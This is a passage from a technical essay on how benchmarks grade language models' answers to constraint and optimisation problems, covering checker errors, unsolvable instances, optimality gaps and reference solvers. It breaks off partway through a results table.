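Suppose a van has to make ten deliveries. Its plan must satisfy 12 constraints: a time window for each delivery, a weight limit, and a rule that the van must first load the parcels at the depot. One plan reaches a customer a minute late. Another reaches every customer on time but never loads the parcels. Each plan breaks one constraint, so a checker that scores the share of constraints met gives both 11/12, or 92%, although the first is nearly perfect and the second delivers nothing. All-or-nothing marking doesn't separate them either, since both plans get zero.

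The share also depends on how the constraints are counted. Song and Cohen give two equivalent models of the queens puzzle. One states the rules as three constraints, each covering the whole board. The other compares every pair of queens. Eight queens form 28 pairs, and each pair needs three comparisons, so this model has 84 constraints. If an answer's only error is that two queens share a diagonal, it satisfies 2/3 of the constraints in the first model and 83/84, or 99%, in the second.

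Weights can handle the delivery example, but somebody has to choose them, and the prompt has to state them so that the language model can make sensible trade-offs. A simpler option is to reject a plan only for violations that make it unusable, and to report the size of each other violation separately. The late plan would then pass, with one minute of lateness reported, and the plan with the empty van would fail.

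### Testing the checker

The simplest test of a checker is to give it the reference solution, which it should accept. The next is to give it answers with deliberate mistakes. These are most useful when each one breaks a single rule, because an answer that breaks two rules will still fail if one of the checks is missing. For the five-coin problem, the following lists are enough to test four checks:

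| Answer | Its only mistake | Check that should reject it |
|---|---|---|
| [12] | There is no such coin | Coins come from the list |
| [3, 3, 3, 3] | It uses one coin four times | Each coin at most once |
| [7, 5] | 5 is smaller than 7 and odd | Order rule |
| [3, 5] | The total is 8 | Target of 12 |

Without the test for repeated coins, the checker would grade [3, 3, 3, 3] as optimal, since it adds up to 12 with a tax of 4.

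Zhang and colleagues used these ideas to audit the official checkers for agent tasks, most of which involve software rather than search problems. A checker had to accept the reference solution and reject some other attempts, such as an empty one or the reference solution with a line removed. They also deleted individual checks to see whether any test answer would reveal the loss, and ran each checker three times to see whether its verdicts changed. When a verdict differed from the intended one, they examined the case by hand. They report defects in official checkers for six benchmarks.

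Human review doesn't remove all such faults. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in the cleaned-up version were drawn from those that passed the review, but a later audit found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong answers.

Checkers written by language models tend to be too strict. Song and Cohen asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to write checkers from the problem descriptions, then ran them on the reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's checkers rejected 14.7% of these correct solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rejected 26%. The experiment didn't measure false acceptances. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tested newer models on agent tasks, measured both kinds of error and found that the generated checkers were less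 reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most false rejections in the analysed records came from checkers that rejected every answer to their task. Running such a checker on a single reference solution would reveal the fault. The checker is also worth inspecting when every model scores zero on a problem type.

Language models that judge answers directly, without writing a program, often accept too many wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a judge with a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% on a set of maths problems. Exceptions include a specialised model that accepted only 2% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

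Another test is to have two people write checkers independently and compare the verdicts. In the audit of 30 constraint checkers, rewritten versions agreed with the originals on 99.98% of a sample of checks, after the auditors had set aside the questionable cases. Song and Cohen report near-perfect agreement between their grader and another benchmark's hand-written tests on the problems the two share. This method is better at finding programming errors than ambiguities, because two programmers may interpret "unique" the same way.

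High agreement can also be misleading when almost every answer fails. If two checkers each passed 5% of answers at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Zhang and colleagues use, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, checkers that agreed on 95% of answers would have a kappa of only $(0.95 - 0.905)/0.095 \approx 0.47$.

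The effect of a checker's errors on a benchmark score depends on how good the language model is. If a share $p$ of its answers are right, and the checker has a false-rejection rate $r$ and a false-acceptance rate $a$, the measured score is

$$m = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a.$$

If a model gets 1% of answers right, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers roughly doubles its score, while a checker that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers makes almost no difference. False rejections matter much more for a model that gets 90% right. A checker that wrongly rejected 14.7% of correct answers, and made no other mistakes, would lower that model's score to about 77%.

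## Unsolvable instances and answers too long to write out

Even an error-free checker can give a misleading grade if an instance has no solution, or if the solution is too long for the language model to write out. Critics raised both objections to *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), an Apple study. The researchers published it in June and revised it in November, partly in response to the criticism.

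The study tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles. Each puzzle gets longer as its size $N$ grows.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping, never backwards | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
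| River Crossing | Row $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

For each puzzle, a simulator replays the model's list of moves. The list doesn't have to be the shortest possible. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each size, kept only responses in the requested format, and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per response.

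On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks but hardly ever with eight or more. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

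### Impossible river crossings

The clearest error was in River Crossing. The first version of Apple's study included instances in which six or more pairs had to cross in a boat for three, and it scored every response to them as a failure. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that these instances can't be solved.

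Six pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. After the last time that all six agents are on the starting bank, the next crossing takes at most three of them and leaves at least three complete pairs. Somebody has to row back, and only a single pair can do so while keeping the pairs complete, which puts at least four pairs on the starting bank. The boat cannot carry four agents, so the next crossing can also take only a single pair, and the boat goes back and forth like this forever. With five pairs, the same steps can leave just three pairs on the starting bank, and their three agents can cross together.

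A program could have found the problem without any proof. The 12 people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, so there are only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ arrangements to search.

The prompt also asked how the group should cross and required a list of boat trips, so a model that correctly concluded that the crossing was impossible had no accepted way to answer. Lawsen writes that models scored zero for reaching this conclusion, but gives no example of a model that reached it.

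In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues include at most five pairs. They also reply that the models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, where 11 crossings are enough. The first mistake there came as early as the fourth crossing. The impossible instances were a real fault in the test, but they didn't cause the collapse, because accuracy had already reached zero on smaller, solvable instances.

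Not all reasoning models collapsed this way, however. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and ten trials per setting. The model had little trouble with crossings in a two-person boat, and it also succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

The 100-pair crossing is long but easy. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their agent, so no move breaks the rule. Success rates were lowest and token use was highest for four and five pairs with a three-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against size can be misleading even when every instance is solvable.

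### How long is too long?

The second objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but 13 disks need about 82,000. The revised study leaves out instances with more than 12 disks.

The prompt also told the models to include complete lists of moves in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list in both its reasoning and its answer would need about 20 tokens per move, so it could fit the solution for at most 11 disks within the limit. But writing out the 255 moves for eight disks once takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model broke off its output, writing that the pattern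 continued and that the full list would be too long.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested this explanation on six models, with puzzles of up to 12 disks that all fitted within the models' limits. They used other language models to find the failures in which a model gave up on the puzzle, saying it was too long. These made up 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's. Apple had tested both models, so stopping early may explain much of the collapse in its study. The share was much lower for some other models, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of their failures were wrong answers.

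A model that stops early might not have succeeded if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no complaints about length. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to remove the length problem altogether. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. (A version in which two copies of the model took turns did worse. It began to struggle at four disks, often moving legally back and forth without making progress.)

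The staged test has a weakness, because each prompt starts partway through the solution and the model must work out which part of the pattern comes next. But a comparison with River Crossing also supports the conclusion that the number of moves alone can't explain why the model failed at the Tower of Hanoi. The same model reliably solved the 100-pair crossing, which takes 197 moves, not many fewer than the 255 for eight disks.

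All-or-nothing grading also makes the decline look more sudden than it may be. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its chance of solving $N$ disks is

$$P_N = q^{2^N - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{N+1} = q\,P_N^2.$$

Since $q$ is close to 1, each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. A model that solved six disks 80% of the time would solve seven about 64% of the time, eight 41%, nine 17% and ten 3%. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was just as reliable on each move.

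This can't be the whole explanation for Apple's results. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would tend to come after about the same number of moves whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Lawsen also objects that such calculations assume that models can't recognise their limits and adapt.

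Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. It failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with ordinary sampling. This suggests that random slips were not the main cause, but the evidence is thin, because without randomness the model gives effectively one answer per puzzle size. On Blocks World, it failed at four blocks at temperature zero, although with ordinary sampling it solved 44.1% of attempts at that size and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

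### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen avoided the length limit by asking models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

The result shows that the models could write down the standard algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out. In one of Apple's experiments, the prompt included the algorithm, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. Writing a program and listing the moves test different skills, so a benchmark that reports only one should make clear which. The Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of search in either form, because a solver that knows the algorithm doesn't need to search.

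A more detailed answer format can help locate errors. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks for each move and the resulting position. The grader can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or gave the wrong positions for the disks.

### When the prompt asks for more than the checker tests

Lawsen's third objection was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", while the checker accepted any correct sequence. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, but a fast method can find one nearly as short. A model that followed the instructions might have used its tokens on a harder problem than the one the checker graded.

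The first version of the Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum number of moves, but this made no difference because all solutions are equally long. Checkers never move backwards, and each red one must pass each blue one exactly once, by a jump, so every solution has $N^2$ jumps and $2N$ slides.

The revised prompts ask only for "the sequence of moves", although the main text still gives the minimum sequence as the objective in Blocks World. Lawsen didn't measure how much the original wording lowered the scores. The revised study still reports a collapse on Blocks World at about 30 blocks.

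### Grading "there is no solution"

Benchmark designers can avoid unsolvable instances by checking each one with a solver, or by generating it from the goal through random legal moves in reverse. A starting position chosen at random may be unsolvable. In the standard sliding-tile puzzle, for example, only half of all arrangements can reach the goal.

Other benchmarks deliberately include unsolvable instances, since noticing that a timetable or route is impossible is useful in practice. The prompt then has to allow "no solution" as an answer. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of 329 instances from 39 problem types, and 30.7% of the instances have no solution. They labelled each instance with a solver and dropped any candidate that it couldn't settle within an hour. This matters because a timeout doesn't show that an instance is unsolvable.

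Their checker tests every proposed solution in full, but it only compares a "no solution" answer with the label. A program that always answered "no solution" would therefore score 30.7%. Without tools, three of the 12 models scored lower than that. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 66.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5%, even though it correctly judged whether a solution existed for 72.0% of the instances. That is only slightly more than the 69.3% it would have got by answering "solvable" every time. The model recognised only 16.8% of the unsolvable instances. These figures imply that it produced a valid solution for about 19% of the solvable ones. With access to Python and solvers, its overall score rose to 70.5%.

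An older model, Llama 3 70B, had a similar bias towards answering "solvable". In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), it reported a solution for up to 80% of logical formulas that a solver had shown to have none.

A grader should also distinguish "no solution exists" from "I could not find one". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to prove that sets of formulas were contradictory. In one case, o3 returned an empty proof and wrote that it had left the proof out because the problem was too complex. The grader counted this as a failure, as it would a false proof. Neither deserves credit as a solution, but admitting failure is less likely to mislead anyone, so it is worth recording separately.

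### Models trained to recognise unsolvable instances

The difference between judging that a solution exists and finding it also matters in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to either give a solution or state that none exists. For each of two problems, they built 10,000 labelled instances, about half of them unsolvable.

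The main problem was minor embedding, which means fitting a network of variables onto a quantum processor whose qubits each link to only a few others. Each variable gets a chain of connected qubits. Chains can't overlap, and if two variables interact, their chains must be linked.

The headline result is that the trained model was right 99.9% of the time, against 78.5% for GPT-5.2. But these figures only measure whether the model correctly judged that an embedding exists. A separate experiment recorded how often the models' embeddings for solvable instances were valid. The last column below combines the two, giving credit on solvable instances only for a valid embedding:

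| Method | Correct yes-or-no judgement | Valid embedding, solvable instances | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no solution" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 8.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 77.5% | 31.2% | 65.6% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 98.5% | 11.2% | 55.1% |
| Trained model, best of eight attempts | 99.9% | 23.4% | 61.6% |

On the combined score, GPT-5.2 with reasoning comes out ahead of the trained model, even when the trained model has eight attempts. The training worked very well for screening out impossible instances, which was one of its aims, but much less well for finding solutions. (Wang, Chen and colleagues also used the model's imperfect answers as starting points for a conventional search program, which then succeeded somewhat more often.)

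The second problem was to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99.8% of the unsolvable networks but only 5.9% of the solvable ones, so its "no solution" answers carried almost no information. The trained model, with eight attempts, was right on 81.9% of the unsolvable networks and 95.8% of the solvable ones. Reporting the two rates separately makes a bias towards answering "no solution" easy to see.

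The trained model was less reliable on instances unlike those in its training data. For minor embedding, it recognised only 75.6% of the unsolvable ones. When it answers that no solution exists, it gives no proof, so a user can't tell which of these answers to trust.

### Asking for a certificate

A stricter grader can require a certificate with each "no solution" answer. Some certificates are very simple. Wang, Chen and colleagues labelled some of their instances with counting tests, one of which works as follows. Suppose each qubit has at most $\Delta$ links and a chain contains $s$ qubits. Holding the chain together takes at least $s - 1$ links, and each of them uses up a connection at both ends. The number left for reaching other chains is at most

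$$s\Delta - 2(s-1) = s(\Delta - 2) + 2.$$

If each qubit has six links and a chain has at most three qubits, a chain can link to at most 14 qubits outside it. If a variable interacts with 15 others, no embedding exists, and a model can prove this by naming that variable.

A more general certificate is a minimal conflicting set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but can if any one of them is removed. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a standard way to look for one, by removing constraints one at a time and testing what remains.

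Take the five coins from earlier (3, 4, 5, 7 and 8), but with a target of 6, which is impossible. There are four constraints to test:

1. Without the order rule, the problem is still impossible, so the rule isn't part of the conflict and can be left out from here on.
2. Without the rule that coins must come from the list, [6] is an answer, so this rule stays.
3. Without the rule that each coin can be used only once, [3, 3] is an answer, so this rule stays too.
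4. Without the target, [3] is an answer, so the target stays.

The constraints that conflict are the list of coins, the rule that each coin can be used only once, and the target. If a model's explanation cited the order rule instead, the explanation would be wrong, even though the answer "no solution" would match the label.

The grader still has to verify that the set is contradictory, which for the coins requires summing each of the 32 possible subsets. The method helps less when the conflict involves nearly all the rules, as in the six-pair river crossing, where the useful certificate is a proof like the one above. Researchers have also developed certificates for planning problems, including a 2017 method cited in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026).

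The grader should accept more than one kind of proof that an instance is unsolvable. Four points that are all linked to one another can't be coloured with three colours, so naming four such points proves that a network is unsolvable. But a ring of five points, all linked to a sixth in the middle, also needs four colours and contains no such group. A grader that accepted only groups of four would reject a correct proof for this network.

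Another check is to change the constraints listed in the certificate and solve the problem again. *Why Not?* (2026) did this for seven satellite orders that a planning program had rejected. The certificates listed 2.1 constraints on average, such as a lack of storage space. Correcting the listed constraints made it possible to schedule all seven orders.

Certificates are also useful when the language model writes a formal model for a solver. If the solver finds no solution, the problem may be impossible, or the language model may have written a constraint incorrectly. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints to the language model so that it can check them against the original problem. In one example, with four linked points and three colours, the language model found that the constraint was right, left it unchanged and correctly reported that there was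 no solution.

The benchmark's own labels need similar evidence, because solvers make mistakes too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example in which z3, a widely used solver, searched for a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and has four elements when combined with itself. z3 reported that there was none, although the full set is an obvious answer. A benchmark that took its label from z3 would have marked every correct answer wrong.

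## Optimality: the reference value and the gap

Once a checker accepts an answer, the grader can measure how good it is by comparing its objective value with a reference value. The grade depends on both the answer and where the reference value came from.

### Exact optimality, tolerance and the gap

The optimality gap measures how far an answer is from the lowest possible cost, which for the five coins from earlier (3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, with taxes of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 5 and a target of 12) is a tax of 4. If $c$ is the answer's cost and $c^*$ is the reference cost, the gap is

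$$g = \frac{c - c^*}{|c^*|}.$$

The list [8, 4] has a tax of 7, so its gap is (7 − 4)/4 = 75%. When the task is to maximise a value $v$, such as profit, the subtraction goes the other way:

$$g = \frac{v^* - v}{|v^*|}.$$

Both versions are zero when the answer matches the reference and positive when it is worse, but the same two values give a different gap in each. If the task were to pay as much tax as possible, [8, 4] would be the best answer, and [5, 7], with a tax of 4, would have a gap of (7 − 4)/7, or 43%. If all values are positive, the gap can't exceed 100% when maximising but has no upper limit when minimising.

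An answer is optimal within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $g \le \varepsilon$. Graders need some tolerance because of rounding and because solvers usually stop once they have proved that an answer is very close to optimal. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 large planning problems taken from research papers, the commercial solver Gurobi stops once it has proved that its answer is within 0.01% of the best possible.

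The choice of tolerance can change a score considerably. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on ten types of business problem and counted the answers within 0.1% of the optimum. When the task was to choose which source should fill each order, 10.8% of answers were within 0.1%, but 36.7% were within 1%. For job-shop scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible, the figure was 34.2% at both tolerances, probably because the finishing times are small whole numbers and even the next-best time is more than 1% later.

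Other benchmarks use different formulas. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides the smaller cost by the larger, which gives [8, 4] a score of 4/7, or 0.57. FrontierCO (Feng, Sun and colleagues) divides the difference by the larger cost, which makes the gap 43% instead of 75%. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the plain difference, which is 3. When the gap is a few per cent, dividing by the larger cost gives nearly the same result as dividing by the optimum. The results differ much more for bad answers. An answer that costs ten times the optimum has a gap of 900% when the difference is divided by the optimum, but 90% when it is divided by the larger cost.

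All these formulas give tied solutions the same grade, and ties are common. A round trip through ten places can start at any of them and go in either direction, so 20 different lists describe the same trip, and different trips may have the same length. Grading by resemblance to a stored solution would handle ties badly. If the stored solution is [5, 7], the infeasible list [7, 5] contains both of the stored coins, while the optimal list [3, 5, 4] contains only one.

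### When the percentage misleads

The gap can be very large or undefined when the reference cost is at or near zero. If the 5 and the 7 were tax-free, the best answer would cost 0 and [3, 5, 4] would cost 3, so its gap would be 3/0, which is undefined. *FrontierOR* avoids dividing by zero by putting a small positive number in the denominator. If that number were 0.001, the gap would be 300,000% and would dominate any average that included it. *FrontierOR* counts how many answers come within 1% of the reference cost, so an enormous gap counts the same as any other failure. Where the proved optimum is zero, it applies an absolute tolerance.

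When the reference value is zero, CO-Bench's formula gives every answer with a positive cost a score of 0, the same as an answer that breaks the rules. This could affect one of its 36 problems, scheduling aircraft landings, where the cost is a penalty for landing early or late. If every plane can land exactly on time, the best cost is zero. The formula also uses absolute values, so a loss of 100 would get a perfect score against a best-known profit of 100. Feng and colleagues prevent this by setting the gap to 100% whenever the two values have opposite signs.

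Adding a constant to every cost also changes the gap, but not which answer is best. If the coin problem included a flat fee of 96 on top of the tax, [5, 7] would cost 100 and [8, 4] would cost 103. The gap would fall from 75% to 3% for the same mistake. Real problems often include such constants. In a prompt that Tso and colleagues print, a car-parts company must choose which distribution centres to open, and must keep one that costs \$42,000 because of an existing contract. Every valid plan includes that sum, so the percentage differences between plans are smaller.

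The plain difference in cost isn't affected by constants, but it depends on the units, so it can't be averaged across problems. Another option is to compare the answer with a simple baseline as well as the optimum:

$$s = \frac{c_{\text{base}} - c}{c_{\text{base}} - c^*}.$$

This score is 1 for an optimal answer and 0 for one that is no better than the baseline. Adding a constant to the objective or changing its units doesn't affect the score. But the score depends on which baseline is chosen, and a weak one makes every model look good.

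### What the reference is worth

References differ in how much is known about them:

| Reference value | What it establishes | What a lower cost would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proved optimum | A correct answer has this cost, and none costs less | An error in the grader or the reference |
| Proved lower bound | No correct answer costs less, but perhaps none costs this little | An error in the grader or the bound |
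| Best known value | Somebody has found an answer this good | Possibly a new record |
| Result of another program | One method got this far in the time it had | The answer beats that method under those conditions |

A lower bound can show that an answer is good without showing that it is optimal. In the coin problem earlier, the lowest tax per unit of value gave a lower bound of 3. The answer [5, 7] has a gap of 33% against this bound, so its true gap is at most 33%, though it is actually zero.

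The references in *FrontierOR* vary in strength. Each of its 180 tasks has five large instances, and Gurobi ran for up to an hour on each instance. It ran out of time on 471 of the 900 instances, so the reference for those is only the best answer it had found. Their median solver gap, which is the difference between the best answer's value and the proved bound as a share of that value, was 24.3%. In a minimization problem with this gap, if the best answer has a value of 100, the true optimum could be as low as 75.7. A language model's program that matched the reference could therefore be as much as 32% above the optimum.

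Claude Fable 5's valid answers to the 50 hardest tasks were therefore able to beat Gurobi's by about 11% on average (measured against the larger of the two values). This would be impossible if the reference values were proved optima. The average shows that the programs often found better answers than a general-purpose solver did in an hour on one processor core.

*FrontierOR* also graded the programs against specialised algorithms from the original research papers, which its developers had reimplemented. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were valid and within 1% of the reference, or better, on 44% of instances when the reference was Gurobi and 39% when it was the specialised algorithms. On the hardest tasks, the figures were 36% and 26%. The specialised algorithms aren't a perfect standard either. They came within 1% of Gurobi's result, or beat it, on only 79% of instances, and some had to be adapted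 because the originals used other programming languages or proprietary software.

CO-Bench shows how much a claim of "beating" a reference depends on which reference is used. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model, used several methods to write programs and revise them over 64 rounds. The best method beat a baseline set by the researchers on 25 of the 36 problems. Programs written by language models beat the best known solutions on three of the 36.

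The two versions of the paper describe the baseline differently. The 2025 version calls it a "human expert", meaning that the researchers spent up to 30 minutes on each problem with any tools they liked, including AI. The conference version, *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026), calls it a "classical solver" that the researchers took about 30 minutes per problem to select and tune. The programs are probably much the same, because in both versions the baseline gives valid answers on every instance for 61.1% of the problems, and the other scores are nearly identical. Neither description implies that the baseline is the strongest method available. It also failed on at least one instance in 14 of the 36 problems, so some of the 25 wins may be due to its invalid answers.

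### Answers that beat the reference

CO-Bench's formula, as printed, penalises new records. It divides the smaller value by the larger, so on a minimisation problem whose best known value is 100, an answer of 95 scores 0.95, the same as an answer of 105.3. *FrontierOR* keeps the sign of the gap, so an answer better than the reference has a negative gap and passes. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write programs for nine scientific and engineering problems, caps the score at 1, so a new record scores the same as a tie.

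When the reference is a proved optimum, a negative gap beyond the solver's tolerance is a warning. No correct answer can cost less, so at least one of these must be true:

- The checker accepted an answer that breaks a rule or misses the goal.
- The grader calculated the cost wrongly.
- The reference solver worked on a different problem, for example one with an extra rule.
- The solver's proof is wrong.

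Suppose a checker forgot to test the coin target and accepted [3, 5]. The tax is 2, so the gap is (2 − 4)/4 = −50%, and the negative sign shows that something is wrong. If the grader recorded only the size of the gap, the answer would look like an ordinary poor one. Tso and colleagues use the absolute value when they decide whether an answer is optimal. They introduced this to handle tiny negative gaps caused by rounding, but it also classes an impossibly good answer as suboptimal.

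The sign of the gap could also have revealed the ambiguity about "unique" coins in SearchBench's prompt. If the checker allowed repeated values but the reference solver didn't, an optimal answer to the easiest instance would have a tax of 44 against a reference value of 52, a gap of −15%.

*FrontierOR* looked for such disagreements by running every checker on every reference solution. This exposed checkers with wrongly coded constraints or overly tight tolerances, and solver programs with missing constraints or wrong cost terms. Fifteen researchers then reviewed the tasks over three weeks, and an average task needed two or three rounds of repair. Running the checker on the reference solution can't reveal an extra constraint in the solver program, because the solution still obeys all the real constraints, but an answer that beats the reference can reveal this error.

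### Matching only the final number

Some benchmarks compare only the final objective value. The language model writes a formal model or solver code, the grader runs it, and the answer passes if the resulting optimum equals a stored number. Tso and colleagues list six benchmarks that work this way: NL4Opt, IndustryOR, Mamo, OptMATH, ComplexOR and OptiBench.

This is convenient, because the grader doesn't need a checker for each problem. But a formal model with a missing rule can produce the right number if the rule makes no difference to the optimum in that instance. The coin problem has two rules that are easy to leave out, and for a target of 12, neither changes the lowest tax:

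| Formal model | Target 12 | Target 10 | Target 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 4 | 4 | No solution |
| Without the order rule | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Without the rule against repeats | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Without either rule | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A grader that tested only the target of 12 would pass all four models, even though the second might return the infeasible list [7, 5]. With a target of 10, a model that allows repeats finds [5, 5], which has a tax of only 2. With a target of 13, the only coins that fit are 5 and 8, and the order rule forbids both arrangements. Testing several instances catches many missing rules, if each rule matters in at least one of them. Checking the returned list would also catch the second model's error if the solver returned [7, 5], but not if it returned [5, 7].

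The stored numbers can also be wrong. People wrote the answer keys for five of the six benchmarks, and the sixth combines synthetic and human-checked data. Tso and colleagues cite reports of data-quality problems in IndustryOR and OptMATH. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a language model that formulates every problem correctly will score about 90%. A higher score would suggest that the model had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, or had seen the keys in training.

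Computing the answer key with a solver removes arithmetic mistakes, but the solver proves optimality only for the formal model it receives, which may differ from the problem stated in the prompt.

### Combining quality with the share of valid answers

A language model that gives few valid answers, all of them good, is hard to compare with one that gives many mediocre ones. *HeuriGym* combines the two qualities in one index. Its references are the costs that expert-written programs achieved. Quality $Q$ is the average of $\min(1, c^*/c)$ over the valid answers, and yield $Y$ is the share of instances with a valid answer. The Quality-Yield Index is their harmonic mean:

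$$\text{QYI} = \frac{2QY}{Q + Y}.$$

The best of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an index of 0.62. The index also counts instances with no valid answer, so it doesn't support *HeuriGym*'s claim that the model's solutions were on average about 60% as effective as the experts'. A model would have an index of 0.62 if it matched the experts on 45% of instances and failed on the rest, or if it gave valid answers to every instance at 2.2 times the experts' cost. The first model would be far more useful to somebody who can use another method when it fails.

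The index can also rank models differently from the ordinary average with failures counted as zero, which is $Q \times Y$. A model with $Q = 1$ and $Y = 0.45$ has an index of 0.62 and an average of 0.45, while one with $Q = Y = 0.65$ has a higher index, 0.65, but a lower average, 0.42. It therefore helps that *HeuriGym* also reports quality and yield separately for each problem. Among later papers, *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) uses the index as its main measure, and *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) reports it alongside quality and yield, setting it to zero when no answer is valid.

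A more basic problem with averaging quality over valid answers is that the set of instances averaged depends on the model. A model that succeeds only on easy instances is scored only on those. In one *HeuriGym* experiment, sampling more randomly raised quality and lowered yield. The more varied programs may have been better, but some of the increase in quality could have come from hard instances dropping out of the average.

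*FrontierOR*'s results show that averaging quality over only a model's valid answers can mislead. Llama 4 Maverick gave valid answers to only 84 of the 900 large instances, and these were on average 1.6% better than Gurobi's. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 514 valid answers, which were on average 1.0% worse than Gurobi's. But on the instances that both models solved, Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Using only shared instances allows a fair comparison of quality, but it leaves out the hundreds of instances that only one model solved.

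Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by repairing every invalid answer. For a round trip, their repair program deletes repeated places and inserts missing ones where they lengthen the route least. Every instance then has a valid answer and counts toward the average. But the grade then reflects both the language model and the repair program. If the model listed only a few of the places, the repair program would build most of the route. The share of answers that needed repair, and the quality of those that did not, would help separate the two contributions.

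### ConstraintBench

ConstraintBench, which appeared in February 2026, shows how these choices affect a published result. It has 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten areas such as staff scheduling, vehicle routing and investment. The language model receives a description of each task in ordinary English and must return the decisions themselves in one attempt, without a solver.

Another language model wrote the scenarios, and Gurobi solved them. Tso and colleagues discarded any task for which Gurobi couldn't prove an optimum in time. Their checker tests each answer against every constraint and recalculates its cost. The recalculation was necessary because each of the six models misstated the cost or value of its own answer on 20 to 34 of the tasks. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a figure 2.3 times the true one.

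The first three columns of results below are from the paper. The last column is the product of the first two, so each infeasible answer counts as zero. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Feasible | Average quality of feasible answers | Within 0.1% of optimum | Average quality, infeasible as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0 | 95.2 | 30.5 | 61.9 |
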